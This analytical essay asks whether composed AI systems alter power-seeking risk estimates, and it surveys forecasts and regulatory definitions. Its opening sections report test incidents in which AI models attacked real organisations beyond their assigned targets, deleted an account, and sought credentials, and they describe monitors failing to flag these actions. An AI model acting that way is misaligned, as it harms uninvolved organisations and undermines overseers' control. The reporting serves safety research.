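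The other incidents began when a model got stuck. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret on its assigned target, then attacked a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours, then broke into a neighbouring system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by accident. It tried to abort eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working, and the model then broke into another organisation's machine.

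The test setup contributed a lot to the incidents. It gave the models internet access, left some with impossible tasks, and didn't specify which systems they could attack. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic normally uses to block cyberattacks. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

Its researchers also replayed parts of the runs with the same models, changing only the circumstances. When they let the internal research model abandon an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's site in about 69% of unmodified replays. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading rather than attacking. A direct instruction to stay away cut the rate to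 zero.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When signs that the internet was real were added just before it committed to the package plan, the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from 11% to about 88%. It still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time, the same rate as before. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

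Anthropic put different models in the same kind of simulated exercise to measure the model's contribution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary test, but differences this large are hard to attribute to the setup. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to train Mythos 5 without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle.

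A run can be dangerous even without an accidental internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. AISI also reports that a model given an accidentally unsolvable task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

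In Carlsmith's terms, Opus 4.7's attack looks partly like a mistaken belief about permission, while Mythos 5's persistence looks more like a problem with its objectives. Mythos 5 sought money, accounts and credentials because they would help with its task, which is power-seeking on a very small scale. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempts at concealment.

These runs also give mixed evidence about the value of readable plans. Mythos 5 wrote openly about publishing a malicious package, so anyone reading along could have intervened. But its repeated statements that the internet was simulated may not have matched its internal state. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text to examine 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. In 44 of them, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. The tool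 sometimes produces false output, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence.

### Failures that appear only in combination

The incidents all involved single instances, so they are limited evidence about networks. Tomašev and colleagues, drawing on 2025 work by Hammond and others, warn that groups of agents may collude or fail to coordinate, and that people may be unable to predict this from each agent's properties. They also expect it to be hard to establish who is responsible when many agents contribute to one outcome.

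The online shop could fail like this without the agents conspiring. Suppose its advertising agent aims to raise sales and its customer-service agent aims to reduce refunds. If the first exaggerates a little and the second becomes slightly stricter, together they cheat customers, which is harmful but isn't power-seeking. Testing either agent alone might not reveal a serious problem.

Measurements of such failures are scarce. The closest in Anthropic's assessment come from its monitors, since an agent and a second model that checks its work form a small composed system. Anthropic later ran one monitor on records of the incidents, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

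Hiding an agent's reasoning wouldn't always help. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused. A different monitor, which can block individual actions in Claude Code, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

This case lends some support to Drexler's separation of roles. Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the instances judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. A separate auditor, even one with the same weights, may therefore judge a situation much better if it sees the raw evidence without the agent's long history.

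A scaffold could also use ordinary software to repeat an instruction before every action, which may keep the instruction from losing its effect. Anthropic found that a reminder to attack only the named targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Agents can also fail together without communicating directly. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for their target. During the attack, the model found user accounts with "ctf" (capture the flag) in their names. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had created them. Such accounts make the site look like part of the exercise, so one agent's mistake may have reinforced another's.

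Direct encouragement from other agents had less effect in an Anthropic simulation based on an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The simulation included a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack. None of the eight production models tested attacked Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that how the components are trained matters a great deal, although the exploits were deliberately simple and the test didn't involve a live network of agents.

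### Which probabilities to change

The table compares a composed system with an integrated agent of equal capability. The changes it lists are judgements based on the arguments and experiments above, because none of those experiments compared two such systems on the same tasks.

| Probability | Change for a composed system | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A component has misaligned objectives | Lower for narrow components, about the same for general models | Mostly argument |
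| The whole pursues an unintended objective although each part does its job | Higher, especially if nobody designed or tested the whole | Argument and hypothetical cases |
| The system seeks power if its objectives are misaligned | Lower if roles, access and checks are separate in practice | Moderate for current models, very weak for much stronger ones |
| Power-seeking grows until people can't stop it | Lower if components have different goals and faults, about the same for copies of one model | Argument only |

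The third probability has the best evidence because Anthropic changed permissions, reminders and exit options while keeping the model fixed, and behaviour often changed greatly. But those experiments used a few runs from one company's models. They also show that the reduction comes from particular restrictions, which an integrated agent could also have, and that splitting a system into parts doesn't guarantee those restrictions.

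Risk estimates should therefore be reduced almost not at all for an orchestrated network in which a general model directs copies of itself, with broad access and no independent checks. They should be reduced more for a network of varied, narrow specialists with limited access and a person approving the important steps. If someone put the chance of power-seeking by a misaligned integrated agent at 40%, the evidence could justify perhaps 30% for the more restricted network, but not 4%, because that would require the restrictions to keep working against systems far more capable than any that Anthropic tested.

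## How published estimates would count composed systems

Forecasters can lower an estimate because of composed systems only if the estimate already counted them. No well-known estimate excludes them. Carlsmith's definition includes them, the people who later answered his questions used the same definition, and most other forecasters gave the probability of an outcome without specifying what kind of AI would cause it. Several of the estimates date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they reflect what people believed then.

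### The six-premise estimate

Carlsmith reached his original 5% by breaking the path to catastrophe into six premises about the world by 2070. He gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. Other people later estimated the same probabilities, including a group of superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. The company Good Judgment collected the superforecasters' answers, and Carlsmith compares them with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, discusses composed systems at length in *Alignment report reviewer questions*.

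| Premise, if those above it are true | Carlsmith, 2021 | Garfinkel | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 30% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 58% |
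| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | About 5% | 0.4% | 1% |

Carlsmith didn't regard his numbers as precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In the May 2022 note, he raised the total to more than 10% but gave no new numbers for the individual premises, so it is unclear which step he had come to think more likely.

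The first premise of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" is the most out of date. The report gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and financially feasible to build APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems by 2070. That was a reasonable guess in April 2021, when the median Metaculus forecast for the first publicly known AGI was 2038. Current agents plan over long tasks and do some specialist work at a very high level, so the premise now looks close to certain. Setting it to 100% and leaving the other probabilities unchanged would raise their product to 7.9%.

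The total covers only unintended power-seeking, so it leaves out AI that gives power to the wrong people and misaligned AI that destroys humanity's prospects in some other way. It is a lower bound even for power-seeking catastrophes, because one could happen without all six premises being true. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases, including systems that seek power without qualifying as APS.

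Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, put the probability that all six premises are true at 30% and the probability of any existential catastrophe involving AI at roughly 35–40%.

### Where composed systems enter the calculation

Composed systems matter most to the second premise, about incentives. Carlsmith gave it a 20% chance of being false, mainly because planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful. For example, people might automate important work with collections of specialised systems that don't together form an APS system. The premise would be false if the economy ran on software like the shop's fixed pipeline, but probably true if it ran on orchestrated networks. He expected simpler systems to be important in either case, and the 20% covers futures in which almost all the systems in use are simpler ones.

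The premise can be true even if builders don't want an APS system. Carlsmith uses "incentives" in the sense that if people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables. Similarly, a shopkeeper may have no interest in software that understands what control over a supplier would make possible. But if the cheapest network that runs a shop well has that understanding, the shopkeeper has an incentive, in Carlsmith's sense, to build an APS system.

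Suppose someone decides that only integrated agents count as APS systems. Suppose also that half of the 80% came from futures in which composed systems are the only APS systems worth building. The second premise would fall to 40%, and the product would fall from 5.1% to 2.6% if the other premises stayed the same. The missing half would now be risk from power-seeking by systems that don't qualify as APS, so a consistent forecaster would add it to the one or two points that Carlsmith allows for such cases. A reader who looked only at the product would wrongly conclude that the risk had halved, when only the definition had changed.

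A broader definition has less effect. If we counted the collections of specialised systems behind Carlsmith's 20% as planning when taken together, and raised the second premise to 100%, the product would rise only to 6.4%. Even that figure is probably too high, because networks of varied specialists with limited access are less likely to seek power successfully, which would lower the probabilities of the later premises.

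He also gives a shorter version of the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. It has no separate premise about incentives. Anyone who uses it and expects AI to consist of modular systems has to factor that expectation into their answer to another question, such as how hard it is to build safe APS systems, where a reader can't easily find it.

### Why the superforecasters' premises don't multiply to their total

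The superforecasters' six probabilities multiply to about 0.2%, but their stated overall probability is 1%. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, answered the questions separately. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and others could join, and reopened them for a last round in May 2023. The published figure for each question is the median of all final answers.

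The median of several products needn't equal the product of the medians. Take three invented forecasters and only two premises:

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 9% |

The median probabilities for the two premises multiply to 4%, but the median total is 9%. The figures differ without anyone having made a mistake, because A and B both think the outcome fairly likely but disagree about which step is the obstacle. Taking the median of each column hides that disagreement.

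The difference went the other way in the superforecasters' first round, where the median probabilities for the premises multiply to about 0.9% but the median total was 0.3%. So the 1% isn't an exaggerated version of a true 0.2% forecast.

Some superforecasters also gave totals that don't follow from their own premises. One of the AI experts gave six answers that multiply to 0.4%, but a total of 15%. Such mismatches could be careless mistakes or deliberate corrections. Critics of arguments with many steps warn of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people underestimate the total because they hesitate to give any step a very high probability or don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimate of the whole differed from the product of the steps. Garfinkel later wrote that his own 0.4% had surprised him, and that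 he would have guessed a couple of percent.

The total therefore better reflects what the superforecasters believed about the whole argument, while the separate premises show where they disagreed with Carlsmith. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%, so they thought it more likely than he did that dangerous APS systems would be attractive to use. Their probabilities for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%, because they expected far less damage to follow and were less sure that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks that last question is largely one of ethics, and he gave their answer less weight than he would give an ordinary forecast.

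How they counted composed systems probably explains little of this disagreement. The choice matters most for the premise about incentives, and 16 of the 21 gave that premise 70% or more in the first round. The choice could have had an indirect effect if some of them gave the later premises low numbers because they pictured modular systems that people could easily correct.

The superforecasters also answered some questions about AGI instead of APS systems. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to an existential catastrophe by 2200. They put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 80%, twice as high as for AGI. The two answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, though Carlsmith isn't sure they differ enough to justify such a large gap. One reason to expect some difference is that a composed system could be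 an APS system without being general. A network that outperformed everyone at hacking, and planned with an understanding of power, would qualify even if it were bad at writing poetry.

### Forecasters who read the definition differently

One of the superforecasters, listed as AI Expert #10, supplied two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two different things. Carlsmith averaged the two sets because including both distorted the medians. The averaged premise probabilities multiply to about 0.005%, but the averaged total is 0.1%, because the product of averages generally differs from the average of the products, and the same is true of medians. Averaging was a sensible way to count one person once, but it removed the exercise's most direct evidence of how much the definition matters.

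Other reviewers of the 2021 report raised the same problem. Lifland and the philosopher David Thorstad both wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, and Thorstad also wanted one of agentic planning. The two agreed on little else. Thorstad's total was 0.00002%, while the highest in the published reviews, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, was over 77%. Readers can't tell from the numbers alone how much of the disagreement is about the future and how much is about what the terms mean.

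Garfinkel gives the most detailed argument for a different boundary. He points out that the tasks in the definition of advanced capability, such as engineering, are mostly done by large networks of people and machines. For example, thousands of people with different skills built and extended the International Space Station. He would bet on a significant degree of modularity in future AI, though one enormous neural network could in principle do all of that work. A modular "AI system" that automates engineering would be rather abstract, more like an institution than a mind.

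He thinks this could change the argument in several ways. Comparisons with human evolution and psychology might become less useful, and comparisons with the design of institutions more useful. Misalignment might come from how developers connect the models rather than how they train each one. Keeping people involved might work better against a danger that arises between components than against a single model that seeks power. He suggests that the report concentrate on relatively unified systems, treat very modular ones as a secondary case, and perhaps define APS systems to exclude "a loose network of thousands of distinct ML [machine learning] models".

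Carlsmith accepts much of this in his replies. He compares the problem to Google, which is an agent in some sense, though imagining it as a very large and powerful human would often lead to wrong predictions. He also agrees that there is more reason for optimism if power-seeking emerges only from the system as a whole. But he doesn't want people to conclude that AI will be modular and that his worries therefore don't apply. In his view, modularity matters only if it makes systems easier to understand or control. He adds that if nobody can hand-code basic thinking tasks, most of the useful thinking will probably happen inside the trained modules, where it is hard to inspect.

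Carlsmith's reply is persuasive about the orchestrated network, where a general language model does most of the reasoning. It is less persuasive about the loose network of thousands of models that Garfinkel had in mind, which may not form a single agent. Garfinkel didn't say how his probabilities would change under the narrower definition. He and Carlsmith both give the incentives premise 80%, so the large difference between their totals comes from other premises, especially the first and third.

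Garfinkel also proposes a simpler definition of an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it significant, lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objects that this would include systems that can generate plans but don't use them to pursue objectives. Under Garfinkel's definition, the shop's plan-writing model might therefore count as an APS system.

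### Which catastrophe researchers had in mind

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers how an AI catastrophe would happen, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Their answers therefore don't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

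Two of the scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The survey didn't ask about composed systems, so the last two columns of the table are inferred from the scenarios' wording.

| Scenario | Needs an AI agent? | Does the counting of composed systems matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence: a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Yes | Yes, if the "single" system could be a network |
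| Influence-seeking: developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence, and these later fail catastrophically | Yes | A little, because a network might seek influence although nobody trained it to |
| Easy-to-measure goals: AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about | Depends on what counts as pursuing a goal | Yes |
| War: people start or worsen a war because of developments in AI | No | No |
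| Misuse: people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe | No | No |

The scenario about easy-to-measure goals depends most on how people count composed systems. If thousands of companies ran Carlsmith's modular executive, which includes a module for predicting earnings, the economy might come to serve predicted earnings at the expense of nearly everything else. Someone who classifies the whole executive as an agent would say that AIs had pursued a measurable goal, while someone who classifies only its modules would see prediction software and a badly designed company, and might choose "other".

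The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. These medians add up to less than 100% for the same reason that the superforecasters' medians don't multiply to their total. Respondents who answered separately about each scenario put a median of 50% on the first three combined, which involve powerful misaligned AI, although the three separate medians add up to at most 37.5%.

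Respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave an estimate of 70% or more, while 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario. They were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69% had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since they started working in the field, possibly because other scenarios had come to seem more likely.

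The scenarios overlap, which makes it harder to divide the answers between agents and tools. Clarke and colleagues defined the scenarios to remove some of the overlap, such as by excluding wars from misuse and excluding the first two scenarios from the one about easy-to-measure goals. But if a government deployed an influence-seeking agent in a war and lost control of it, the result would fit both the war and influence-seeking scenarios. The researchers later acknowledged that the scenarios weren't fully exclusive.

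The survey also defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AGI would have prevented if one had been built. A catastrophe like this, caused by too little AI, need not involve an agent or a composed system. The researchers confirmed that they had meant to include such cases, but they couldn't be sure that respondents had understood this.

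### Estimates that specify only the outcome

The other well-known estimates specify a catastrophe but not the kind of AI that causes it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century. "Unaligned" suggests a system with goals, or something close to them, but it doesn't specify how the system is built. An orchestrated network that caused such a catastrophe while pursuing the wrong objective would fit his wording as well as a single model would.

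In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked instead about deaths. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the institute ran the four-month tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while AI specialists gave 12%. For 2030, the figures were 0.01% and 0.35%.

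Tournament participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared and well before companies sold agents built around language models, so they had little reason to think about tool-using loops. One participant complained that their group hardly argued. Another suspected that people had avoided going above Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure because the question materials presented those figures as the pessimistic view. If so, the tournament's agreement with the older estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

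The research group AI Impacts used the broadest wording in its 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked about "future AI advances". A better orchestrator is an AI advance even if nobody has trained a new model, so the question clearly covers composed systems. Only a minority of the 2,778 researchers answered this version, because the survey used several wordings, and their median estimate was 5%.

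*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the question and gave a median of 50% before the event began. The paper attributes much of the difference to the audience, who had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. The organisers had also added a remark about AI development being "unimpeded" and asked people to choose from ranges rather than write a number. The two surveys were more than two years apart, and AI had progressed in that time. Neither wording mentions the AI's structure, so a different view of composed systems is a much less likely explanation than any of these.

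For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any source and then "directly caused by AI". For many of its questions, it asked them to assume a particular pace of AI progress. The word "directly" could affect whether forecasters count the human-directed pipeline. If a person used narrow tools to design a pathogen and then released it, some forecasters would attribute the deaths to AI and others to the person. An orchestrated network that did the same thing without approval would be much easier to classify as a direct cause.

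Public statements are usually even vaguer. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported an estimate that at least has a clear outcome. Other statements use "p(doom)", informal for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use it to mean literal human extinction, while others include disasters short of that. A survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but someone could hold that policy view with a p(doom) of 2% or 60%.

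Reclassifying composed systems doesn't change what an outcome-only question covers. If a network of AI agents kills a tenth of humanity, those deaths count whether the network is classified as one agent, fifty agents or a collection of tools. The classification changes only how much of the risk an analyst attributes to agents, which matters when calculating the share of risk that a narrow-only rule would cover.

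A reminder about composed systems could still have changed some answers. A forecaster who pictured one giant model in 2022 might have given a higher number, though others may have included composed systems from the start. Clarke and colleagues' respondents gave "other" a higher median than any named scenario, so at least some people who study AI risk assign substantial probability to dangers that aren't on a list.

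The table sets out what would happen to each estimate if an analyst stopped counting composed systems as agents.

| Estimate | Number given at the time | How the wording treats composed systems | Effect of no longer counting them as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | About 5%, then over 10%, by 2070 | Includes those that meet the APS conditions | Product of the premises falls, but the allowance for non-APS power-seeking should rise to match |
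| Superforecasters, 2023 | 1% by 2070 | Same definition, though one forecaster read it in two ways | Same as for Carlsmith, with smaller numbers |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% by 2070 | Same definition, with a suggestion to exclude loose networks | Same as for Carlsmith, but he gave no revised numbers |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020 | Median of 50% for three misaligned-AI scenarios, if an AI catastrophe happens | Silent, though one scenario requires a "single AI system" | Probability moves between scenarios, mostly towards "other" |
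| Ord, 2020 | About 10% by 2120 | Silent, but the AI must be unaligned | Total stays the same, and the part due to agents falls |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 2.13% (superforecasters) and 12% (experts) for over 10% of humanity dying, by 2100 | Silent | Total stays the same, and the part due to agents falls |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Median of 5%, no date | Silent, but "AI advances" is broad enough to include them | Total stays the same, and the part due to agents falls |
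| Harvard audience, published 2026 | Median of 50% before the event | Silent | Total stays the same, and the part due to agents falls |

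## How laws and proposed bans define composed systems

A rule can remove risk only from systems that meet its own definition, so the covered share depends on how lawmakers write that definition.

Lawmakers can define what a rule covers in three main ways. Whether a model rule applies depends on how a model was trained or what it can do. A system rule covers the deployed product, including its scaffold and tools. A use rule covers what people do with the product, or the harm it causes.

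The table shows how one invented rule of each kind applies to the test systems. The model rule bans any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. The system rule bans software that chooses and carries out its own steps across many kinds of tasks. The use rule requires a licence for AI that spends money without a person's approval.

| Test system | Model rule | System rule | Use rule |
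|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-writing model alone | Banned if the model is over the limit | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tool-using loop | Banned if the model is over the limit | Banned | Needs a licence |
| Fixed pipeline | Allowed, since narrow predictors are small | Allowed | Needs a licence |
| Orchestrated network | Banned only if one of its models is over the limit | Banned if the network counts as one system | Needs a licence |
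| Human-directed pipeline | Banned only if one of its models is over the limit | Allowed | Allowed |

The model rule could ban a harmless writing assistant and allow a network of smaller models that runs a business by itself. The system rule classifies the five designs much as Carlsmith's planning condition does, but an inspector has to find the whole network before applying the rule.

A use rule classifies a system by the purpose people give it, so it is poorly suited to the risk Carlsmith estimates, which comes from systems that go beyond that purpose by seeking power in unintended ways. The Claude models that broke into real organisations during tests in 2026 had been assigned practice exercises, and a rule based on that assignment would have classified them as low-risk.

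### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines all three approaches. Its rules for models apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers must document these models and summarise their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", they must also carry out adversarial testing and report incidents, among other duties. A model falls into that category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission can consider the model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding.

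The EU AI Act's rules for systems apply to any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition allows for varying levels of autonomy and doesn't require a single model or developer, so an orchestrated network can count as one AI system.

The EU AI Act does not define "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agents meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. When an agent is built on another company's model, both the model and the system are therefore regulated, often with a different company responsible for each.

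How strictly the Act regulates a system depends mostly on its use. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk and needs risk management, human oversight and a formal assessment, while one with the same architecture that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties. If the shop's network were used to choose warehouse staff, it would become high-risk even if its components stayed the same.

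The Act therefore doesn't keep general agents off the market, though it may make them safer. It bans some practices, such as harmful manipulation, but it doesn't ban any of the five designs for how it is built. Even the fixed pipeline probably counts as an AI system, because its predictors infer their outputs, although a purely rule-based program probably wouldn't.

### Who answers for the whole

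According to Nannini and colleagues, a company that combines an orchestrator with three specialists may have built one AI system or four, depending on whether the specialists are sold separately or work only as internal parts. The number of systems determines how many conformity assessments the company has to complete. These are the checks that a high-risk system must pass before sale.

When several companies supply the parts of a system, each must work out whether it is a "provider", the Act's term for the party with the main duties. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an existing system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Several companies in the same supply chain may meet these conditions at once.

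Under the Commission's guidelines on models, a company that trains someone else's model further becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Writing a scaffold requires no training computation, so a company could turn a plan-writing model into a very capable agent without taking on the duties of a model provider. It would still have duties as the provider of the resulting system.

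These rules work best when somebody assembles the parts before selling them. The provider of a high-risk system must have written agreements with its suppliers, but it can't have signed one in advance with the operator of a new tool that its agent finds while running. The Act places almost no duties on these operators. Testing every combination in advance isn't feasible, because an agent that can use any of $k$ tools at each of $n$ steps has $k^n$ possible sequences, which is a million for ten tools and six steps.

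Nannini and colleagues also find that no EU instrument explains how to combine risk assessments along a chain of providers. If the shop bought its advertising and customer-service agents from different companies, each company could assess its own agent properly and still miss a harm that only the combination causes.

Official guidance had not filled this gap by April 2026. The EU's AI Office had published nothing specific to agents and called its thinking on them "only preliminary". The Commission had also missed a February deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. In March, the European Parliament and the Council backed delaying many high-risk duties until December 2027. Nannini and colleagues expect the Act's technical standards to leave out networks of agents and tools found at runtime, but they had to infer much of this because most drafts were confidential.

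The Act's wording suggests that the gap is narrower than it first appears. Its definition of an AI system covers composed systems, and a company that sells a complete network is responsible for it as a product. The Act mainly lacks a method for judging the network as a whole. The gap is much wider for a loose collection of agents that find each other at runtime, because no company has put the whole system on the market, so none is clearly required to assess it.

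### Proposals closer to a narrow-only rule

Three proposals would go further than the EU and restrict systems for being too general or too capable. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would regulate AI more strictly the more it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to more capable AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar in the United States, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency sets rules.

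| Proposal | Operative wording | May builders join parts that are each lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Strong autonomy includes AI that "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks | Yes, if people strictly control the whole and it stays within computing limits |
| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity" | Yes, unless the result is superintelligent |
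| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities in many domains | Not if the result meets the definition |

Aguirre gives the clearest answer on composition, since he openly endorses composite systems on the condition that they are strictly controlled. People must be central to what the system does and make the key decisions themselves. Where the system does act alone, its developer must guarantee limits on its actions and give a well-supported numerical probability of failure. The human-directed pipeline could meet this standard, but the orchestrated network probably couldn't, because nobody can yet give such a number for a language model that invents its own steps.

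His licensing scheme sets requirements according to how many of the three properties a system has in strong form. A system with two needs registration, independent audits and a safety case, which is a documented argument that its risks are acceptably low. A system with all three also needs approval before training, guaranteed limits on its risk and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove. The scheme prohibits only systems that also exceed a computing limit, so it would allow even a fully general agent within that limit if its developer could provide those guarantees.

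Aguirre's proposed computing limit covers composed systems because it caps the total computation behind any AI output at $10^{27}$ FLOP, including the training of every neural network that contributed to it. Suppose an orchestrator took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train and each of three specialists took $2 \times 10^{26}$. Each model is within the cap, but an output that depends on all four exceeds it, with a total of $1.1 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. If the specialists were copies of the orchestrator, their shared training would presumably count once and the system would be allowed. The cap therefore restricts systems of varied models more than systems of copies, although varied models are less likely to share the same faults.

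Aguirre's count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. A new count starts when a shopkeeper rewrites what one specialist passes to the next, but not when the shopkeeper approves everything unchanged. This roughly separates real human direction from a formality, though it treats a shopkeeper who carefully reads each plan and finds nothing to change the same as one who never reads them.

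The draft treaty instead sets its limits per training run, banning any run above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requiring approval for any above $10^{22}$. Joining four approved models trained with $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP each wouldn't break the ban, even though their combined training computation would be more than three times the limit for one run. A scaffold doesn't change a model's parameters, so running a scaffold isn't training, and the treaty's definition of frontier methods explicitly excludes prompting. The treaty also encourages research on specialised applications, so a builder could have a large supply of lawful narrow parts.

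The treaty bans superintelligence "by any means", including by assembly. But it presumes that developers are aiming for superintelligence only if they exceed the training limits without authorisation. For an assembled system, someone would have to show that it could destroy humanity, which is hard to establish before the system attempts it. Scher and colleagues want the treaty's research restrictions to cover better methods for running models as well as training them. These restrictions might therefore prohibit inventing a much better orchestrator, though not using an existing one.

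Sanders and Casar set a lower threshold. According to their summary, the ban covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive ability, though Cappelletti described it as covering those that exceed it. A company that joined permitted parts into a covered system would break the law, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The penalties also apply to attempts to circumvent the ban, which might include splitting a network among several companies. It is unclear from the summary whether connecting a model to other systems counts as modifying it. If it does, the plan-writing model could be illegal even without a scaffold, because someone could easily add one.

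### Testing the parts or the whole

Regulators can check components more easily than whole systems. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and inspectors can measure how much computation the training uses. A trained model also has a fixed set of parameters. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a US discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office in June, defines an AI model as such a set. A scaffold may be a few pages of code that someone can write in an afternoon and change the next day, and testing the model's parameters does not test the scaffold.

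Rules that test the whole system solve that problem but can also cover ordinary automation. Under Aguirre's scheme, the shop's fixed pipeline might need registration, audits and an approved safety case, even though it can't plan. He gives financial trading bots as an example of strong autonomy, so a program that orders stock without supervision might qualify too. If its demand predictor is as good as a human expert, the pipeline also has strong intelligence by his definition. It would then have two of the three properties, which is enough to trigger those requirements. Scher and colleagues say their definition of AI may also be too broad and should leave out spellcheckers and image recognition.

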